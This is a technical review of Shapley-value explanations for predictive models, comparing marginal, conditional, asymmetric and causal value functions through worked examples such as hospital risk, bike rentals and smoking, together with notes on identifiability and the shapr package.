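Two other models showed the same pattern, with the genes' share rising from 0.122 to 0.170 in one and from 0.075 to 0.143 in the other. In a simulation where a gene strongly influenced disease state, the share of variation credited to the gene rose from 0.25 to 0.48, and the share credited to disease state fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

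This is a good argument against concluding that genes are irrelevant because the C-index fell by only 0.023. But the model and its predictions are the same in both columns. The increase from 0.130 to 0.173 comes from the decision to put genes first, so it is not new evidence that genes matter. The small drop is still the more useful number for some purposes, such as when a doctor who already knows a patient's tumour stage wants to know what a genetic test would add before deciding whether to order it.

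The researchers warn against reading their values as causal effects without further assumptions. They avoided do-interventions because these would require knowing whether hidden common causes or mutual influence produced the correlations with age, gender and tumour side. They say this is often unknown in clinical prediction.

### Does order matter under the marginal rule?

In a supplement, van de Wiel and colleagues work through a linear model $f=\beta_1G+\beta_2D$, where $G$ is a gene and $D$ is disease state. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of $D$ given $G$ is $\gamma G$. With the gene first, the conditional rule gives

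$$\phi_G=(\beta_1+\beta_2\gamma)\,G,\qquad \phi_D=\beta_2(D-\gamma G)$$

The gene gets credit for its direct effect and its effect through disease state. This credit equals the total effect in a standard mediation analysis, which separates a variable's direct effect from its effect through another variable. For example, if $\beta_1=1$, $\beta_2=2$, $\gamma=0.5$ and both features equal 1, the gene gets 2 and disease state gets 1. The marginal rule gives the gene 1 and disease state 2.

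The supplement adds that restricting the order makes no difference under the marginal rule, because that rule treats the features as independent. This is true for the linear model, and for any additive model $f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$. Under the marginal rule, feature $i$ then adds

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$$

whatever coalition $S$ it joins, so all orderings give the same answer.

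The remark is false when features interact. In the XOR example with no link, the features are independent, so the marginal and conditional rules agree. The values are 1/4 and 1/4 when both orders have equal weight, but 0 and 1/2 when $X_1$ always enters first. Order still matters because the effect of one feature can depend on the value of another even when the two are independent.

The mistake doesn't affect the cancer results, which use the conditional rule. But it could mislead someone who applies the marginal rule to a random forest and assumes that the order doesn't matter, because random forests usually contain many interactions.

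### Softening the order

With the weightings so far, we either require one feature to come before another or express no preference between them. The priority-aware Shapley value of Lee and colleagues also lets us favor one order without requiring it. They developed it partly for dividing credit among training examples, some of which may be copies of others, but it also works for features.

The user draws a graph of strict requirements and gives each feature a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A larger weight makes the feature likely to come later, wherever the graph leaves a choice. The probability of a permitted ordering $\pi$ is

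$$p(\pi)\;\propto\;\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the feature in position $t$, and $M_t$ contains those of the first $t$ features that the graph would allow in position $t$.

We can think of filling the positions from last to first, choosing among the available features in proportion to their weights. With equal weights, this procedure alone would not make all orderings equally likely. If genes must come before stage and age can go anywhere, age is last half the time, so genes–stage–age has probability 1/2 and the other two orderings have 1/4 each. The factor $|M_t|$, the number of available features, corrects this to 1/3 each, so equal weights give the distal weighting.

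In the XOR example, we can leave out the doubtful arrow and give $X_2$ a larger weight. If $\lambda_2$ is three times $\lambda_1$, then $X_1$ comes first with probability 3/4, and when the output is 1, the shares of $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 1/8 and 3/8. As the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ grows from 1, the shares move smoothly from 1/4 and 1/4 towards 0 and 1/2, so we can include a vague belief about the order without having to reduce the share of $X_1$ to 0.

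However, each weight applies to a single feature, not to a pair, so raising $\lambda_2$ makes $X_2$ likely to come after every feature that the graph leaves free, even if we suspect only $X_1$ of influencing $X_2$. Even extreme weights can't relax or reverse an ordering that an arrow in the graph requires.

Perhaps the most practical use is to see how much an explanation depends on the order. Lee and colleagues varied one feature's weight at a time, from 1/256 to 256 times the others, and tracked its Shapley value. On the census data, with a new neural network, the values of age, sex and race fell when these features came later, while those of native country, relationship and occupation rose. The value of marital status was among the most stable.

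They also compared the two-layer order from the original census study with a more detailed graph, which adds relationships that an AI system suggested, such as education before occupation. The values changed noticeably. Removing or adding a single arrow in the detailed graph typically shifted the values by less than 5% of their overall size, although a few arrows mattered much more. Testing the arrows one by one can therefore show which causal assumptions are worth asking an expert to check.

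## Replacing conditioning with intervention

Restricting the order leaves the value function as it was, so obesity can still get credit for sleep apnea when a hidden predisposition causes both. Heskes and colleagues change the value function instead. Their causal Shapley values use

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

The value of a feature set $S$ is the model's average output after someone sets those real-world features to their values in the case we are explaining. Anything those features influence changes in response, while their causes keep their usual distribution. If the intervention acted on the model's inputs instead, this definition would reduce to the marginal rule, as Janzing and colleagues argued.

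Causal Shapley values satisfy all four Shapley properties, including symmetry, when all orderings have equal weight. If we allow only orderings that put causes before their effects, we get asymmetric causal Shapley values.

### Drawing the missing features after an intervention

Suppose we know the whole causal graph, and no hidden variable influences two features at once. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor per feature, where $pa(j)$ stands for the direct causes, or parents, of feature $j$:

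$$p(x)=\prod_{j\in N}p\big(x_j\mid x_{pa(j)}\big)$$

Setting the features in $S$ overrides whatever normally produces them. We therefore delete their factors and keep the rest:

$$p\big(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S)\big)=\prod_{j\in\bar S}p\big(x_j\mid x_{pa(j)}\big)$$

This is the truncated factorisation. To use it, we go through the missing features in causal order and draw each one given its parents. A parent in $S$ keeps the value we set, and a missing parent has the value we have already drawn.

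If we know only the temperature in the causal chain season → temperature → humidity, the distribution of season and humidity depends on whether we set the temperature or observe it. Setting it gives $p(\text{season})\,p(\text{humidity}\mid\text{temperature})$, while observing it gives $p(\text{season}\mid\text{temperature})\,p(\text{humidity}\mid\text{temperature})$. Intervention and conditioning therefore both adjust humidity to the temperature, but only conditioning also adjusts the season.

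In the earlier hospital example, the predicted risk of death is 0.2, plus 0.7 for severe illness, minus 0.1 for intensive treatment. Severity influences treatment, so setting illness to severe raises the treatment rate from 50% to 80% and gives an average risk of 0.82, the same as observing severe illness. Setting treatment to intensive doesn't change severity, so half the patients are still severely ill and the average risk is 0.45, compared with 0.66 when we observe intensive treatment.

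For a severely ill patient on intensive treatment, whose predicted risk is 0.80, the shares are:

| Rule | Severe illness | Intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Conditional | +0.23 | +0.07 |
| Asymmetric conditional (severity first) | +0.32 | −0.02 |
| Causal | +0.335 | −0.035 |

Treatment now has a negative share without any restriction on the order. In this example, the asymmetric causal shares equal the asymmetric conditional ones, because setting severity to a value gives the same distribution of treatment as observing that value.

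### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can affect the output through its own input slot and through other features that it influences. Heskes and colleagues separate the two. Let $S$ be the features that come before feature $i$ in some ordering, and let $R$ be the features that come after it. When $i$ enters, it adds

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_i)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\big]$$

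Two things change between these terms. The value $x_i$ replaces the random $X_i$ in the model's input, and the features in $R$ respond to the intervention on $i$. To separate the changes, we add and subtract a middle term in which only the first has happened:

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\big]$$

$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S,x_i)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,x_i,X_R)\mid do(x_S)\big]$$

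Averaging each part over the orderings splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect share.

In the hospital example, suppose severity enters first. Changing only the severity input raises the average risk from 0.50 to 0.85, a direct effect of +0.35. Higher severity also raises the treatment rate from 50% to 80%, which lowers the risk to 0.82, an indirect effect of −0.03. If treatment enters first, severity still has a direct effect of +0.35, but its indirect effect is zero because treatment is already fixed. Averaging the two orders gives severity a share of +0.335, made up of +0.35 direct and −0.015 indirect. Treatment's share is entirely direct because treatment doesn't influence severity.

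Under the marginal rule, the distribution of the missing features does not depend on the coalition. The two terms of the indirect effect are therefore equal, so the indirect effect is zero and marginal values contain only direct effects. A genetic marker that affects a prediction only by changing other features gets no credit, even if its influence is strong.

We can split conditional values in the same way by replacing each intervention with an observation, but the "indirect" part may then not be a causal effect. Treatment's conditional share of +0.07 splits into −0.035 direct and +0.105 "indirect". The +0.105 arises because treated patients are more often severely ill, although treatment does not cause severe illness.

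### Four explanations of one correlation

Heskes and colleagues compare the rules on four causal graphs that all produce the same data. Suppose the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2$, which ignores its first input. Let both features have mean 0, with $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid x_1]=0.9\,x_1$. The output to be explained is 1, at $(1,1)$.

In the chain, $X_1$ could be season and $X_2$ temperature, and these are swapped in the fork. In the other two graphs, $X_1$ could be obesity and $X_2$ sleep apnea, which share a hidden common cause in one graph and influence each other in the other.

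Under every rule, $v(\emptyset)=0$ and $v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=1$, because the output is $x_2$. Only $v(\{1\})$ varies, and it is 0.9 if knowing or setting $x_1$ shifts the expected value of $X_2$ and 0 if it doesn't.

If $v(\{1\})=0$, the shares are $(0,1)$ in either order. If $v(\{1\})=0.9$, they are $(0.9,0.1)$ when $x_1$ enters first and $(0,1)$ when $x_2$ does, which average to $(0.45,0.55)$. So there are only three possible answers:

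| Rule | Chain, $X_1\to X_2$ | Fork, $X_1\leftarrow X_2$ | Hidden common cause | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Conditional | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| Asymmetric conditional | (0.9, 0.1) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| Causal | (0.45, 0.55) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| Asymmetric causal | (0.9, 0.1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) |

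The marginal and conditional rules each give the same answer for all four graphs because they use only the data and the model. Asymmetric conditional values are correct for the chain and the fork, but they still assign obesity 0.45 when a hidden cause produces the correlation. Both causal rules assign obesity zero in that case and 0.45 when the two conditions influence each other.

In this comparison, the conditional values equal the causal values when features influence each other. This supports Rozenfeld's complaint that conditional values treat correlation as causation in both directions, at least when they are read causally. The marginal values equal the causal values when the correlation between features comes entirely from hidden common causes. Someone who interprets either kind as a real-world effect has assumed the corresponding causal graph, probably without meaning to.

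For the chain, the causal and conditional values agree only because the model ignores the cause. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid x_2]=0.9\,x_2$ as well, and vary the model:

| Model (chain, $X_1\to X_2$) | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f=x_2$ | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| $f=x_1+x_2$ | (1, 1) | (1.45, 0.55) | (1.9, 0.1) |
| $f=x_1$ | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

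When $f=x_1$, the conditional rule gives the effect credit because it carries information about its cause. The causal rule gives the effect no credit, since setting it changes neither the cause nor the output. The difference between the two rules in a chain therefore depends on how heavily the model uses the cause directly.

By a lemma in *Null importance* (2026), a feature with no causal effect gets a causal Shapley value of zero. However, a feature that has an effect can also get zero. In the same chain, let $f=x_2-0.45\,x_1$. At $(1,1)$, $x_1$ adds $0.9-0.45=0.45$ when it enters first and −0.45 when it enters second. These average to zero, even though setting $X_1$ on its own would change the average output by 0.45. Reporting the direct and indirect shares separately, here −0.45 and +0.45, would reveal the cancellation.

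### Explaining the model or the outcome

Causal Shapley values are also called do-Shapley values in some papers. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats the two names as equivalent, but its value function is the expected outcome $Y$ after an intervention, whereas Heskes and colleagues use the model's expected prediction. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether they explain a predictive model or the process that generates $Y$.

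The distinction matters when a model predicts well from something that doesn't cause the outcome. Suppose a model predicts rain from a barometer reading. Moving the needle by hand changes the prediction but not the weather, so the reading gets credit when the value function uses $f$ and none when it uses $Y$. Causal Shapley values, as Heskes and colleagues define them, include causal influences among the features but explain the prediction, so a large value for a feature doesn't show that changing it would change the outcome.

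### The bike-rental experiment

For their main test on real data, Heskes and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The seven features were the number of days since the start of 2011, two numbers for the time of year, the temperature, the "feels like" temperature, wind speed and humidity. Heskes and colleagues assumed that the first three could influence the four weather features but not the reverse.

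Across the test data, marginal Shapley values attributed the predictions mostly to temperature, while causal Shapley values gave season much more credit for busy summers and quiet winters.

They then compared two days in 2012, one in October and the other 3 December. The temperatures were 13 and 13.27 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both the temperature and the prediction were fairly low for October but high for December. The paper gives the October date as the 10th, but a plot in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, a set of slides by co-author Bucur, gives it as the 9th. The 9th seems more likely because the code for a later replication also selects that date.

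| Rule | Credit for the two predictions |
|---|---|
| Marginal | Almost all to temperature, with much the same explanation for both days |
| Asymmetric conditional and asymmetric causal | Mostly to season, with almost identical results from the two rules |
| Causal | To both season and temperature, with different explanations for the two days |

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the explanations differ. The model is $f=x_2$, and the features follow the chain from before, with $x_1$ for season and $x_2$ for temperature. The temperature is −0.3, slightly below the yearly average, on both an October day and a December day. The season value is 0 in October and −1 in December, so the normal temperature is 0 in October and −0.9 in December.

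| Rule | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Causal | 0 | −0.3 | −0.45 | +0.15 |
| Asymmetric causal | 0 | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.6 |

The December day is cold for the year but warm for December. The marginal rule compares it only with the whole year, so temperature gets a negative share. The asymmetric rule compares it only with other December days, so temperature gets a large positive share. The causal rule averages the two comparisons.

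Heskes and colleagues left ordinary conditional values out of their two-day comparison. Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, repeated the experiment with the shapr package and included them. The conditional values for the two days were "extremely similar" to the causal values, and Olsen concludes that conditional values also sensibly balance season and temperature.

This weakens the experiment as evidence for interventions. It shows that using the dependence between season and temperature matters, but a rule that needs no causal graph also uses that dependence. The causal and conditional rules probably nearly agree here because the trees rely directly on temperature far more than on season, as the marginal values show. The table of chain models shows the same near-agreement in that case. A model that relied heavily on season would have been a better test.

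The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Heskes and colleagues also had doubts about the experiments. According to the meta-review, some found the illustration "very sketchy". The meta-reviewer asked for complex cases where giving all the credit to the root cause is not the better choice.

The paper's supplement has a second example, a small neural network that predicts dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Its features include age, gender, education, several biological markers and the number of copies a person has of APOE4, a genetic risk factor. The dependencies between features were fairly weak, so marginal and causal values were quite similar. The asymmetric causal values attributed more to APOE4, which received all the credit for its effect through amyloid beta, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. On this dataset, the choice of order mattered more than the choice between the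 marginal and causal value functions.

### The psychological argument

Heskes and colleagues defend their choice partly with norm theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to this theory, people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and what counts as normal depends on the context. A Shapley value makes a similar contrast, with the distribution of the missing features determining what counts as normal. Few people would think of 13 degrees the same way in December as in October, so the marginal explanation seems counterintuitive.

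For someone interested in the weather and the seasons, this is a good argument against marginal values, but it doesn't favor causal values over conditional ones, which also reflect what is normal for the season. If anything, the contrast with a normal December day is closest to the asymmetric rule, where temperature always enters after season.

"Causal Shapley Values" cites other theories, about how people judge causes, that bear on the choice between equal weights and a restricted order. One holds that people imagine several scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orderings. Another holds that people mainly credit or blame the root cause in a chain of events over time, which resembles the asymmetric rule. The paper suggests that asymmetric values may be preferable when there is a clear order in time, and that equal weights are much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model. In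 the XOR example, the causal values with equal weights approach the marginal ones smoothly as the link between the features weakens.

None of these theories is about Shapley values, and Heskes and colleagues called for user studies to check whether their explanations meet people's needs. No published study seems to compare causal Shapley values with marginal or conditional ones.

The closest work, *Outcome-Explorer* (2021), describes a study in which non-experts used either an interactive causal graph or SHAP's charts to understand a model. Because the study compares the graph with attributions, it doesn't show which value function produces better attributions.

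Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, gave 127 volunteers explanations of a simple AI system's decisions. Some explanations were causal and others were counterfactual, describing how a different input would have changed the decision. People who saw counterfactual explanations predicted the system's decisions no more accurately than those who saw causal ones, but were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted them more. A user study of causal Shapley values would therefore need to test what people can do with an explanation as well as whether they like it.

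### Unrealistic inputs return

When we set an effect and let its cause vary freely, we create combinations that the data may never contain. Suppose the two features in the chain are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. Among cases where we observe $X_2=2$, $X_1$ averages 1.8 and is negative in only about 2 of 100,000. If we instead set $X_2=2$, $X_1$ keeps its usual distribution, so half of the model runs used to compute $v(\{2\})$ pair $X_2=2$ with a negative $X_1$, which almost never happens in real data.

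The explanation can then depend on how the model extrapolates. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be binary, and let $X_1$ cause $X_2$ and determine it completely, so the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, except that its output at the impossible input $(0,1)$ is some number $d$. To explain the output of 1 at $(1,1)$, we need

$$v(\emptyset)=\tfrac12,\qquad v(\{1\})=1,\qquad v(\{2\})=\frac{1+d}{2},\qquad v(\{1,2\})=1$$

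and the causal shares are

$$\phi_1=\frac{2-d}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac d4$$

With $d=0$, the first feature gets 1/2 and the second gets 0. With $d=5$, they get −0.75 and 1.25, although the predictions on real data are the same. The output at the other impossible input, $(1,0)$, doesn't affect these shares, because setting the cause changes the effect to match. The marginal shares depend on the outputs at both impossible inputs.

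With $d=1$, the model is $f=x_2$ and each feature gets 1/4. With $d=0$, it agrees with $f=x_1$ on every input that the causal rule uses here, and the shares are 1/2 and 0. So the causal rule, unlike the conditional rule, can explain two models differently even though they agree on all real data. It can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use, which the marginal rule never does. Heskes and colleagues want this second property because the unused feature acts through the other one, but the first property is harder to defend.

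*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* classifies do-based values, including those of Heskes and colleagues, as off-manifold, like marginal values. This is fair for the chain and for a hidden common cause, but not when features influence each other, because the causal values then equal the conditional ones and need no unrealistic inputs.

The same paper tests the problem on a chain with a correlation of 0.85 and a true outcome of $Y=X_1$. The altered model returns the right answer inside a region that holds 99.9% of the data and adds $5x_2$ outside it. Its test error was still zero, but the do-based values ranked the second feature above the first for more than half of 500 points. ManifoldShap, which discards inputs outside the region, did so for about 10%. When the model was exactly $f=x_1$, however, ManifoldShap still made this mistake for 4% of points, while the do-based values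 never did.

An intervention is arguably supposed to create new combinations of feature values. A gardener can heat a greenhouse in January, so it makes sense to ask what a model of plant growth predicts for warm air in winter. But the model's training data may not include such cases, and its prediction may then be a poor guide to what would happen. For impossible combinations, such as a husband who has never married, the question makes no sense.

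When we know the complete causal order and there are no hidden common causes, asymmetric causal values equal the asymmetric conditional values, so they avoid these inputs. The direct and indirect effects can still depend on them, because the middle term in the split changes a feature's input without updating the features it affects. In the binary example, $x_1$ enters first and adds 1/2 in total. If the output at $(1,0)$ is 0, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 1/2. If that output is 5, the total is still 1/2, but the direct effect is 2.5 and the indirect effect is −2.

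## The causal knowledge required and how interventions are computed

The truncated factorisation works only if we know the whole causal graph and no hidden variable influences two features at once. Heskes and colleagues consider this "hardly realistic" in practice, so they designed their method to work with less. The variants need very different amounts of causal knowledge:

| What we must supply | What it determines | Variants |
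|---|---|---|
| Nothing causal | – | Marginal, conditional |
| A partial causal order | Which coalitions count | Asymmetric conditional |
| A partial order, plus the reason why the features in each block are correlated | The effect of every intervention | Causal, asymmetric causal |
| The full causal graph, including hidden common causes | The effects of some or all interventions, depending on the graph | Causal, do-Shapley |
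| A full structural model | The effect of every intervention | Causal, do-Shapley |

A structural model consists of a causal graph and, for each variable, an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and random noise. Anyone who has one can simulate an intervention by overriding some of the equations. But most people who want to explain a prediction know at best a rough causal order, such as "age comes before income".

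### Blocks of features with no known order

Suppose a bank knows that age can affect income and debt but not the reverse, and it does not know the causal order of income and debt. A causal chain graph puts age in one block, called a chain component, and income and debt in another, with an arrow from the first to the second.

To compute causal Shapley values, we need to know what happens to debt when we set income. This depends on why the two are correlated among people of the same age. Income and debt may share a hidden cause, such as parental wealth. Setting income doesn't change parental wealth, so in this case we draw debt from $P(\text{debt}\mid\text{age})$. If income and debt instead influence each other, for example because people borrow more when they earn more and work longer hours when they owe more, we draw debt from $P(\text{debt}\mid\text{age},\text{income})$. In both cases age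 keeps its usual distribution, because income doesn't affect it.

Heskes and colleagues ask the user to label each block with one of these two explanations. Their Theorem 1 then gives the distribution of the missing features after any intervention:

$$p\big(x_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S)\big)=\prod_{\tau\,\in\,\text{hidden cause}}p\big(x_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid x_{pa(\tau)}\big)\prod_{\tau\,\in\,\text{mutual influence}}p\big(x_{\tau\cap\bar S}\mid x_{pa(\tau)},\,x_{\tau\cap S}\big)$$

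Here $\tau$ is a block, and $pa(\tau)$ contains the features in the blocks with arrows into $\tau$. The two products differ only in that the second also conditions on $x_{\tau\cap S}$, the features in the same block that we have set. The right-hand side contains no do-operator, so we can estimate it from observational data.

The proof uses the rules of Pearl's do-calculus, which specify when we can ignore an intervention or treat it as an observation. We can ignore interventions on later blocks, because changing an effect doesn't change its causes. We can treat interventions on earlier blocks as observations, because no hidden variables link different blocks in the chain graph. Within a block, we ignore the intervention if the features share a hidden cause and treat it as an observation if they influence each other.

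If we put all the features in a single block, the hidden-cause label gives marginal Shapley values and the mutual-influence label gives conditional ones, as in the two-feature graphs, however many features there are. Heskes and colleagues show that asymmetric conditional values equal asymmetric causal values if every block has the mutual-influence label. Anyone who reads asymmetric conditional values as causal effects therefore assumes that no hidden causes operate within the blocks.

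### What the label changes

Let age, income and debt be jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Age has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others, and income and debt have a correlation of 0.7. The average debt is then $0.5\,\text{age}$ if we know only age, and $0.2\,\text{age}+0.6\,\text{income}$ if we know both age and income. Suppose the model outputs debt itself, and we want to explain its output for a person with a value of 1 on all three features.

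| | Hidden cause | Mutual influence |
|---|---|---|
| $v(\{\text{age}\})$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v(\{\text{income}\})$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| $v(\{\text{age, income}\})$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of age | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Share of income | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of debt | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Both columns use the same data and model, so whether income gets a quarter of the credit or none depends only on the label.

There is no label for unknown relations between features. In the bike-rental experiment, Heskes and colleagues had "no clue" how to represent the relations between the weather features, so they labelled these features as influencing each other. But mutual influence is itself a strong assumption, as the table shows.

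Income may also affect debt while sharing a hidden cause with it. The 0.6 in the formula is then only partly a causal effect, and income's share is 5/12 of the causal part. This share is between 0 and 0.25 if the effect and the hidden cause both increase the correlation, and outside that range if they act in opposite directions. The chain graph can't represent this case, and we can't determine the proportions from the data, but computing the values with both labels shows how much they depend on the choice of label.

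### How shapr draws the samples

Heskes and colleagues implemented their method by changing the sampling step in an early version of shapr, and assumed normally distributed features. According to Olsen, the current version works with every Monte Carlo method in the package. The user lists the blocks of features in causal order and marks whether each one is confounded by a hidden cause.

The program goes through the blocks in that order and draws the missing features of each. To compute $v(\{\text{income}\})$ for the person above, it would:

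1. draw an age from the overall distribution of ages;
2. draw a debt given that age, and also given an income of 1 if the block has the mutual-influence label;
3. run the model on the drawn age, an income of 1 and the drawn debt.

It repeats this, say, 1,000 times and averages the outputs.

Olsen lists the sampling steps for a coalition in the bike-rental data, where the blocks are the day count, the two season numbers, and the four weather features. If the coalition contains only one of the season numbers, shapr first draws a day count, then draws the other season number given the day count, and finally draws the weather features given the day count and both season numbers.

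In this example, the code calculates both season numbers from the day count, so setting one of them while the day count varies creates contradictory dates, such as a day in January with a season number from July. Neither paper discusses this problem. The Gaussian method doesn't detect the contradiction, because over two full years the day count has almost no linear correlation with the cosine that serves as one of the season numbers. It is also unclear what intervening on a season number would mean. Grouping all three into a single "date" feature would avoid the problem, and shapr allows such groups.

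The pseudocode in the supplement by Heskes and colleagues also seems to contain a mistake. When several features in a block with a hidden cause have not been set, it draws them independently of each other. They should be drawn jointly, as in Theorem 1, because the hidden cause still links them. The difference doesn't matter for a linear model, but it does when features interact. If the model's output were income times debt, $v(\{\text{age}\})$ would be 0.70 for our example person with joint draws and 0.25 with independent ones.

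We can't use the regression methods from the section on estimation to estimate causal values, because those methods learn from the model's outputs on real rows, where features are observed rather than set. For the same reason, $\text{MSE}_v$ doesn't measure how good a causal estimate is, although the package reports it for causal values too.

Causal values require the same number of coalitions as conditional values, but each coalition can need several rounds of draws. Heskes and colleagues write that existing code for conditional values extends to causal ones "without additional computational complexity". Olsen timed both on the bike data, with the two temperature features merged to leave six players. Explaining 144 predictions with all 64 coalitions took 4.8 seconds for conditional values and 15.4 seconds for causal ones. Requiring causes to enter first reduced the number of coalitions to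 12 and the times to 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, respectively.

### When a graph and data are not enough

If we know the full graph, we don't need to choose a label for each block. But hidden variables in some graphs make it impossible to work out the effect of an intervention from data. An effect is identifiable if every structural model that fits both the graph and the data implies the same value for it.

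*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* gives a small example that fails. A hidden variable $U$ affects both $X$ and $Y$, and $X$ may also affect $Y$. We can think of $U$ as the severity of an illness, $X$ as the dose of a drug and $Y$ as the patient's health. Doctors match the dose to the severity, so $X=U$. Both $U$ and the noise $E$ are standard normal. Now compare two models:

$$Y=X-U+E\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y=E$$

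In the first model, the drug improves health and the illness worsens it by the same amount. In the second, neither affects health. Because $X=U$ for every patient, both models produce the same data. But setting everyone's dose to 2 gives an average health of 2 in the first model and 0 in the second. More data of the same kind could not distinguish the models, but an experiment could.

Hidden causes don't always prevent identification. In a standard textbook case, smoking leaves tar in the lungs, tar causes cancer, and a hidden gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Suppose half the population smokes, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar deposits. The cancer risks are:

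| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 40% | 20% |
| Non-smokers | 30% | 10% |

The gene affects tar only through smoking, so we can find the effect of setting tar by averaging the risk over smokers and non-smokers, which gives $0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.30=0.35$ with tar and 0.15 without it. Smoking affects cancer only through tar, so the risk if everyone smoked would be $0.9\times0.35+0.1\times0.15=0.33$. The risk among actual smokers is higher, at 0.38, because they are more likely to have the gene.

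### Explaining the outcome

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-Interventions* (Jung and colleagues, 2022) proposed do-Shapley values, which explain the real outcome $Y$ instead of the prediction. In the smoking example, $v(\emptyset)$ is the overall risk of 0.25. For a smoker with tar, setting only smoking gives $v(\{\text{smoking}\})=0.33$, and setting only tar gives $v(\{\text{tar}\})=0.35$. Setting both also gives 0.35, because smoking makes no further difference once we set tar.

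A well-trained model would predict a risk of 0.40 for this person. If we explain that prediction instead, setting smoking gives an average output of 0.38, and setting tar gives 0.35.

| What we explain | Smoking | Tar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome (do-Shapley) | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
| The prediction (causal Shapley) | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.15 |

Smoking gets an extra 0.05 in the second row because the model uses it as a sign of the gene. That extra amount correctly explains the model but would overstate how much never smoking would have lowered the person's risk. The do-Shapley values add up to 0.10, so they don't account for the full difference between this person's predicted risk and the average.

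The choice also affects what causal knowledge we need. If we explain a prediction, hidden causes of $Y$ don't matter, because we can compute the model's output for any input. Only hidden causes shared by features can make the values unidentifiable. In the drug example, the model has a single input, so its causal Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction, however the hidden severity affects the patient.

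The ID algorithm is an existing test that takes a graph and an intervention and determines whether the effect is identifiable. For do-Shapley values, *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* proves that we need to run it only on the coalitions with a single feature. If all of those effects are identifiable, so are the effects for every larger coalition, and if any of them is not, neither are the do-Shapley values. With 20 features, this means 20 checks instead of as many as a million, and we can do them before training anything. If a check fails, we need stronger assumptions, such as linear effects, or additional data.

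### One learned model for every coalition

Even when all the effects are identifiable, each may have its own formula. The smoking example needed one calculation for tar and another for smoking. Deriving and estimating a separate formula for each of thousands of coalitions would be impractical.

Parafita and colleagues avoided this in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) by training one structural model on the data. The model learns how each variable depends on its direct causes and on noise. To compute $v(S)$, we hold the features in $S$ at their values, generate the other variables in causal order, and average the resulting $Y$. The same trained model works for every coalition.

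If an effect is identifiable, any structural model that fits the graph and reproduces the data distribution gives the right answer, even if its equations differ from the real ones. But a trained model still returns a number when the effect is not identifiable. On the drug data, it could learn either of the two equations for $Y$, and its output would not show that the other fits equally well, so we have to check identifiability first.

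### Merging coalitions with the same value

Parafita and colleagues also noticed that many coalitions must have the same value. In the smoking example, setting tar alone has the same effect on the outcome as setting both smoking and tar. So their program stores each value it calculates and reuses it for equivalent coalitions.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* takes this further by sorting all the coalitions into groups with equal value. For a coalition $S$, we drop every feature that can reach $Y$ only through other members of $S$. What remains is the smallest coalition in the group. We then add every feature outside $S$ whose paths to $Y$ all pass through $S$, which gives the largest. Every coalition between the smallest and the largest has the same value, so the Shapley value becomes a sum over groups:

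$$\phi_i=\sum_{c} w_i(c)\,v(c)$$

The weight $w_i(c)$ is the sum of the ordinary Shapley weights of the coalitions in group $c$, with a plus sign for those that contain $i$ and a minus sign for the rest. In the smoking example, the three groups are the empty coalition, smoking alone, and the two coalitions that contain tar. Tar's weights for these groups are −1/2, −1/2 and 1, so its share is $0.35-\tfrac12(0.25)-\tfrac12(0.33)=0.06$, as before.

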